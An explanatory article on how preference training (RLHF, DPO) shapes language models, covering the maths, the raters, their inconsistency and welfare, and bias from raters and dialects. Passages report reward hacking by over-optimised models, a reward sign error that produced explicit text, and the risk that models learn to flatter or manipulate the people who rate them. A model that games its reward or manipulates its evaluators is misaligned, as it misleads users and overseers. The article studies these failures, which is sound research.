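# Ethical harms of training language models on human preference data

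## How does human preference data change a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or state the truth rather than a common misconception, because people writing on the internet do these things only some of the time.

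To turn a language model into an assistant, developers train it further on preference data. These data record which of two or more answers a person judged better, or how a person rated an answer. Developers pay or recruit people, called raters, annotators or labellers, to make these judgements. The most widely used procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it at OpenAI to tasks such as continuing a story cheerfully, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. The best-known early demonstration is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its raters preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters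 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### From two answers to a score

Before any preference training, the developer has people write good answers to many prompts (about 13,000 for Ouyang and colleagues) and trains the model to imitate them. The result is called the reference model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the example prompt "Please suggest a drink." Given this prompt twice, the reference model recommends coffee once and tea once. A rater reads both answers and picks coffee. The dataset records the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the rater's reasons.

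Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to prompts. To save time, they showed a contractor four to nine answers at once, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

The next step turns the records into numbers. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The assumption is that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x,y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

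P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 0.85 gives 70%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing.

A reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising

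−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

averaged over all the records, with y_w the winning answer and y_l the losing one. Whenever the reward model scores a loser above a winner the loss is large, and the fitting pushes the two scores the other way. If 70 raters in 100 pick coffee, the loss is lowest when coffee leads tea by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The same gap would come from 100 raters who disagree among themselves and from 100 identical raters who each waver.

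Training uses a reward model because people can't supply nearly enough judgements. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human judgements for a task and then had the reward model score two million answers. From this point on, predictions of what the raters would have said replace their actual judgements.

### Maximising the score under a penalty

In the last stage the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still gives the objective in the form that the early papers used. The developer looks for the model π that maximises

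E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. E[r(x,y)] is the average score of answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over those same answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It measures how far the distribution of the model being trained has moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when the two are the same. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

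A reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), does the maximising by trial and error. The model writes an answer, and the reward model scores the complete answer. The algorithm subtracts a small penalty for each token, based on how much more likely the token is under the trained model than under the reference model. It then raises the probability of answers that score well after these penalties.

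For any one prompt, the best possible model has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers. It serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1, so papers often leave it out and write π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to". The proof uses π* for the right-hand side of the equation. The objective then rearranges to β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

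Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and β sets how steeply. Suppose the reference model recommends tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, while 70% of raters prefer coffee. Coffee's score is then 0.85 higher than tea's, and the ideal solution multiplies coffee's initial 40-to-60 odds against tea by exp(0.85/β).

| Penalty weight β | Factor on coffee's odds | Coffee | Tea | KL divergence |
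|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 42% | 58% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 61% | 39% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.91 |

At β = 10, the ratings hardly change the model. At β = 0.1, tea almost disappears from the model's answers, even though three in ten raters prefer it. At β = 1, coffee ends up at 61%, between the reference model's 40% and the raters' 70%, because training multiplies the reference model's odds of coffee by the raters' odds.

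A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling both β and every reward does not change the solution. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1 and set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

Because the reference model's probability for an answer is multiplied by a factor based on the answer's score, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its score. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes penalised training as reweighting answers that the starting model already supports. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the same formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior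 belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it. On either interpretation, the reference model's leanings still affect the result.

Real training only approaches this ideal. Ziegler and colleagues trained models on a task where they knew the true reward and could estimate the optimum. After two million answers, the models were still well short of it, but longer training closed most of the gap.

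### Why the penalty exists

When β is zero, the objective is simply to produce the answer with the highest score. But the reward model was trained on answers like those the reference model writes, so its scores for other kinds of answers are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories cheerfully, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, and it produced strings of words such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

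Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisers against a single reward model, from lightly to heavily optimised, and asked human raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. One over-optimised model's summary of a man's post about wanting to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and several of its other summaries ended with "pls halp". Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

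The penalty also keeps the model's answers varied. Stiennon et al. and Rafailov et al. both give this as one of its purposes, since a model trained only to maximize reward tends to repeat a single high-scoring answer.

A penalty for straying from the reference model does not protect against a bad reward. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. The instructions had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in intelligible language, while the researchers slept. This kind of penalty keeps text close to what the reference model might plausibly write, but the reward, which is based on the raters' judgments, determines which text counts as good.

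### The same ideal solution without a reward model

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues removed both steps by running the ideal solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it is the same for coffee as for tea, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. The term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the two language models and the raters' choices:

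−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model by minimising this loss. It raises the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones, with each measured against the reference model. In the drinks example with β = 1, the loss is lowest when coffee's odds against tea have grown by a factor of 2.33, as in the table. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models in these tests had at most 6 billion parameters.

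RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution but approach it differently. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not throughout training, and they say this makes it more prone to overfitting. A mathematical result about the ideal solution therefore applies to both methods, but an experimental result for one may not hold for the other.

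### What β means in different papers

Papers use different symbols for the penalty weight. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes it as τ, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* writes it as 1/η. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a larger β takes the model further from the reference model, and a β of 10 is a penalty weight of 0.1. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), β is unrelated to the penalty and measures how reliably a person's choices follow their own utilities, meaning how much each answer is worth to them.

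Here β always means the penalty weight, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Choice sharpness, written κ, is the reliability of people's choices.

### Preference data beside newer sources of reward

Human ratings are no longer the only feedback used to train language models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a move beyond them to feedback that AI systems generate. In one such method, Constitutional AI, people write principles and a language model uses them to compare answers. Researchers have also turned written rubrics into rewards for tasks where no program can check the answer, as in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness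 directly.

The alternatives do not fully replace human raters. Automatic checks need a known right answer or a working test, so they cannot grade advice about a quarrel with a friend. AI judges avoid the cost of human ratings, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) notes that they can inherit the biases of the human raters they imitate. Human preference data therefore remains central. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, counts it among the most influential ways of fitting models to human preferences.

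The cause of a flaw in the reward also depends on where the reward comes from. If a proof checker rewards a false proof, somebody specified the checker badly, as Shapira and colleagues observe. A systematic bias in a reward learned from people, however, reflects their own judgements, which the reward model has reproduced accurately. Three harms can follow. The reward model may learn the raters' biases and pass them on to the language model. Training may favour what most raters prefer so strongly that minority preferences disappear from the model's answers. And because the reward predicts human approval, the model may learn to win that approval by flattering, misleading or otherwise manipulating the people who judge it.

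## Who are the raters, and do their answers record real preferences?

A reward model predicts the choices of the people who supplied its data. Very few people supplied the data for the two projects that set the pattern for today's assistants. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Anthropic recruited mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do piecework online. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that about 20 of these workers had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers first vetted them.

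### Who they were and what they had to do

Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) covers 324 people in the United States whom Anthropic recruited to provoke its models into harmful answers. They were 79% white, close to the national figure, but 66% had a degree, twice the national share. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

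OpenAI chose raters partly by testing whether they ranked answers the way its researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Anthropic instead spot-checked how well people wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges.

The raters' instructions matter as much as who the raters are, because neither company simply asked them what they liked. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had written, and had to infer what each customer wanted. The researchers told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when rating training data, and to reverse that order in the final evaluations. A contractor following instructions could therefore rank the same two answers one way for training and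 the opposite way for evaluation.

Anthropic's workers held their own conversations with the model and picked the better of two answers at each turn. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In the red-teaming task, workers picked the *more harmful* answer, so their choices there record the reverse of a preference. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

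### How often raters agree, and where the 37% comes from

OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't explain the agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So one contractor's choices predict another's fairly well, at least within this workforce.

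Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers 63% of the time on average, over about 320 comparisons. This appears to be the source of the often repeated claim that RLHF raters disagree with each other 37% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, mistakenly treats the 63% as a rate of agreement among raters. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor and suspected that the sample was a bad one, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

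The researchers designing the assistant disagreed with the workers whose preferences trained it in more than a third of cases, while random choices would have produced disagreement in half. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which suggests that some of the disagreement was noise in individual workers' answers that disappeared when the model learned from many workers.

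Anthropic never obtained a useful agreement rate among its workers, who each judged a conversation they had written. When the researchers asked workers to review each other's conversations, those who raised harder subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. Judging raters by their agreement scores can therefore penalise those who ask difficult questions.

Newer datasets collect several judgements of each pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs, and found that raters disagreed on about 39% of them, not counting pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. Agreement among MultiPref's raters was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.39 among raters for HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,000 pairs.

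The 39% is the share of pairs on which *any* of the raters diverged, which is a different measure from the old 37%. It grows with the number of raters. Suppose four people each pick the same answer 90% of the time. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, yet at least one of the four dissents on 34% of pairs. Carelessness explains only part of the divergence. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of the same two datasets that attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error.

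### A broader pool, and less disclosure

The most ambitious attempt to include a broad range of raters is a research dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which contains 8,011 conversations with language models and 68,371 scored answers from 1,500 people. The participants came from 75 countries and included samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the same data. Before chatting, each person filled in a survey and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. The researchers encouraged controversial and value-laden topics, where they expected people to differ, and linked every score to the profile of the person who gave it.

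PRISM is limited to English speakers who do paid online tasks through Prolific, a recruitment platform for research. But it shows that a developer could publicly describe its raters without naming them.

Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds or training. The limited disclosure described earlier suggests that this is still largely true in 2026. Researchers studying the question therefore keep returning to two papers from 2022, though neither describes the people who rate answers today.

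The pool of raters has widened in one respect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) notes that ordinary users can now send OpenAI feedback, and that by January 2024 they could do so from 193 countries. But this doesn't tell us which users send feedback or how much weight the company gives it. The missing information matters because models tuned on different groups' ratings behave differently, as the next section shows.

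### Are the answers preferences at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to question whether the data contain preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave answers that were close to random. They had no opinion and supplied one when asked. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference on the spot. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having 10% mortality, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

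Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What the rater is doing | How it shows up | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering only because the task requires it | The same item gets very different scores at different times, for no visible reason | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Building a judgement from whatever stands out | The score changes when the wording does | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
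| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task, the answer or the scale | An obvious failure gets a high score, or the order of the answers changes the result | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real attitude, which may be weak | The score holds over time, across wordings and across related items | Train on it |

The tests all measure consistency. When a rater scores items twice on a 100-point scale, for example, consistency is the share of items on which the two scores differ by at most 15 points. When the rater chooses between two answers, it is the share of repeated items on which they pick the same answer again.

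The tests can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to catch this. The tests can also confuse indifference with having no attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a rater who repeats their own choice only half the time probably has no attitude, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same behaviour from a person who has considered two answers and finds them equally good.

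### What the tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored the same exchange differently. They found 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A third scored an answer that just repeated the prompt at 47 and 1.

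The researchers classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because all 44 were selected for inconsistency, they can't be used to estimate how often raters are consistent, and the 57% classified as non-attitudes can't be generalised to preference data as a whole. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified every greeting as a non-attitude largely because they had decided that nobody has views about greetings.

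The broader figures for PRISM are even weaker evidence that raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues count 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 similar ones, or 20%, but their filtering steps show that only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers. In most of the rest, the rater had scored different answers to the same prompt, and a rater should give a good answer a higher score than a bad one.

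The repeats may also not have been separated in time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people scored two answers from the same model at every turn, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Several of the 44 cases involve remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person", which few people would type again on another day. Some of these people may have been looking at two identical answers side by side, which is a weak test of whether their scores are stable. This is an inference from how PRISM worked, and it probably doesn't apply to the greeting, which could have opened several conversations.

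The second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, gives firmer evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts where the same people had rated both, and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

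In the other four pairs, one prompt was plainly worse, such as a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of ratings of these pairs, the rater scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. Across both kinds of pair, 11.6% of ratings were strongly inconsistent. The paper also reports 36% for PluriHarms, but that figure includes every gap of 15 points or more, even gaps in the expected direction on pairs that should differ.

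There are only seven pairs, and one researcher decided which were equivalent, but a substantial minority of raters still seem to respond to wording when they should respond to content. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary preference data. Both datasets use 100-point scales, and a person's scores can drift even if they rank two answers the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier, and that raters probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

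Even where raters do answer at random, the damage may be limited, because errors have to be skewed in one direction to do serious harm. In the drinks example, 70% of people prefer coffee. If a fifth of the recorded answers are coin tosses, coffee's recorded share falls to 66%. Its lead in the reward model shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but it still ranks first.

### Would removing inconsistent raters silence anyone?

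Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors are systematic. They report in their abstract that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Neither figure quite matches the paper's own analysis.

The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

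The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only consistent raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only inconsistent raters flipped it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% could be the 17 flips out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 flips out of about 150. If the dataset is nearer the larger size, keeping only consistent raters flips about 11% of prompts, and the rest of the 18.6% comes from keeping only inconsistent ones. The simulation also has no comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many close verdicts flip by chance.

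The bigger problem is what "inconsistent" means here. For this analysis Ghafouri and colleagues did not use repeated items. They took each rater's scores on all the prompts within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from all that rater's ratings).

Two people might rate the same prompts about self-harm, which range from a worried parent's question to a request for methods. If one gives every prompt 90, and the other gives the parent's question 5 and the request for methods 95, the first will probably score as more consistent by this measure, although the second is the one paying attention to the prompts. People who condemn whole topics will tend to score as more consistent than people who judge case by case. This may largely explain the strong negative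 correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm ratings.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could silence a demographic group if its members were inconsistent more often than others. Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether race, gender, age, education, income, politics or religion predicted inconsistency among 97 raters, and found almost no relationship. That is reassuring, though 97 people are too few to say much about small minorities. However, the filter would remove the more permissive raters, so a model trained on the remaining ratings would learn a stricter idea of harm and probably refuse more requests. Removing these raters corrects the data if they were careless but discards the better judgements if they were judging case by case, and the measure of inconsistency cannot distinguish the two.

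Repeating items directly would be a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between, which they estimate would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. People with mixed feelings will still fail more often than people with fixed ones, so a strict cutoff would exclude them disproportionately. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving partly consistent answers less weight instead of discarding them, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether either approach produces better reward models.

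### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's judgement might also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Their paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters.

If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, then the recorded preference for that answer rises by f × δ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 20% of judgements affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, though no one has measured either value. With these values, an even split becomes 53 to 47. More data will not correct this, because strain shifts all the affected judgements in the same direction. The reward model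 then scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher. At a penalty weight of 0.1, ideal training would take two answers that started equally likely to 77 to 23 in favour of the comforting one.

Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material, may make correlated judgements. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes both the preferences and the bias harder to estimate, although it does not make the bias larger.

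The proposed audit would check whether raters' choices drift within a working session, after runs of upsetting prompts, and around changes in company policy. Stable choices would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test is whether raters' preferences shift as they see more distressing material, but only the developers and their vendors hold the records needed to run it. Outsiders can test whether trained models respond to distressing prompts with excessive comforting language, but finding this would not show that tired raters caused it, because the company may have wanted that style.

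### What the work does to the raters

The harm to raters would matter even if it never affected a model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that most of the public evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling, where workers sort violent or abusive material for hours. Reports describe high daily quotas, insecure contracts, little mental health support and pressure to continue while distressed. There is much less direct evidence about people who rank model answers, and it would be wrong to assume that the same findings apply to them.

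However, the same vendors often supply both kinds of labour, and reporting on data work in general describes low pay, precarious contracts and vendors billing far more than they pass on to workers. Some people may move between the two jobs, but public sources don't show how many. Preference rating can itself be disturbing, because users write to chatbots about abuse, suicide and violence. Anthropic's red-teaming workers had to provoke harmful answers and choose the worse one. Bai and colleagues warned them about upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the ordinary task.

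OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts from 2022 are fairly favourable. In OpenAI's survey of its contractors, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair, and all 19 were glad to have done the work. But OpenAI ran the survey itself, and about half the contractors did not answer. Anthropic paid its red-teaming workers on Mechanical Turk $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which it calculated would come to at least California's minimum wage, and paid those on Upwork $20 an hour.

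Piecework shifts risk onto the worker, since a slow or broken interface means less pay for the same time. Anthropic raised rates for slower tasks and often paid bonuses when something went wrong. Piecework may also have affected the data. Bai and colleagues noted that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons from Anthropic's regular team.

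## How do biases in the ratings and in the starting model reach the trained model?

Even ratings that accurately record people's preferences can include prejudices along with sound judgements. A bias that many raters share does not average out, so the reward model scores the favoured feature as if it were a sign of quality. The trained model can also have a bias that no rater holds, because developers build both it and the reward model from language models that already have biases from their pretraining text.

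Both kinds of bias fit into the formula for the ideal model. Suppose two answers are equally good, but y₁ has a feature that raters favour, such as extra length. Let θ be the amount that the raters' bias adds to its score, and φ the amount that comes from the language model underneath the reward model. Then

odds of y₁ against y₂ = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((θ + φ)/β).

Pretraining can therefore affect the result in two ways, through φ and through the reference model's odds. Because training divides the bias by β, a slight bias can have a large effect, as in the earlier example of strained raters who favour comforting answers.

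Researchers can separate the effects of the raters from those of the starting model by holding one of them fixed. They can train the same starting model on different people's ratings to see how the raters affect the result, or train different starting models on the same ratings to see how the starting model affects it.

### Same models, different raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts were all about gender, and many were hostile. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

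The paper's abstract reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The regression tables show that these figures are odds ratios, so the differences in ratings are smaller than they sound. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. If half of White participants found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would, and if half of liberals did, about 56% of conservatives would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

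Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. The choice of raters for one quality did not significantly affect the models' scores on the other.

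The paper describes these differences as improvements, but that depends on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, yet the judge scored the models tuned on their ratings as less so. Perhaps these participants were more lenient, and their ratings separated good answers from bad ones less sharply. Or perhaps they recognise a kind of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't capture. Two experts checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 85% of them, but that doesn't show whether Black participants would prefer the model tuned on their own ratings.

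Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and used the ratings, which lets us compare the raters' influence with the developer's:

| What changed | Versions compared | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' politics | Liberal or conservative | 0.049 (emotional awareness) |
| Raters' ethnicity | White or Black | 0.046 (emotional awareness) |
| Raters' gender | Women or men | 0.035 (toxicity) |
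| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 (toxicity) |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or take a majority vote | 0.084 (toxicity) |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or only unanimous ones | 0.203 (toxicity) |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 (toxicity), 0.055 (emotional awareness) |

The choice of raters mattered about as much as the choice of scale, and less than how the researchers handled disagreement between raters. Some of the larger differences probably come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85.3% of the 1,761 answers, so the unanimous set contained only about 260. For the two-point scale, the researchers converted the five-point ratings and left out every neutral one.

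Majority voting leaves fewer ratings to train on, which can't fully explain its weaker result, because averaging also leaves only one rating per answer and reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping them all (by 0.229, against 0.242). Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves some of a minority's objection. If two people rate an answer's toxicity as 2 out of 5 and a third rates it as 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

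Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and rewards each one relative to the rest. It did much worse than DPO here, but this comparison is harder to generalise because it used one small dataset about one topic.

### Dialects

A trained model's bias against a dialect could come from the ratings or from the starting model. African American English, for example, has its own grammar and pronunciation, and people who don't speak it often misjudge it as careless or rude. Raters might give it lower scores, or the starting model might have been trained on too little of it.

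Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score. They used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it scored the answer with the PIN higher when the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

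All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English above their translations into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Training on such scores would push an assistant to answer everyone in mainstream English. Some speakers of African American English may want that. In a study cited by Mire and colleagues, speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is easier to condemn, since nobody wants a reward model to misjudge an answer because of its grammar.

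The main weakness of these tests is the translation. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated social media posts produced by the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward text as well as dialect. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. Nine models favoured African American English, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no significant preference. This test has a weakness too, because tweets without a prompt are unlike the text that reward models normally score.

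A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found no uniform penalty. It gave ten reward models reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer in both. Eight models scored the two dialects significantly differently, but the differences were small, and which dialect scored higher depended on the subject. The models tended to score standard English higher on algorithms and African American English higher on logic and planning. The preference reversed between one developer's reward model built on a base model and its reward model built on an instruction-tuned model.

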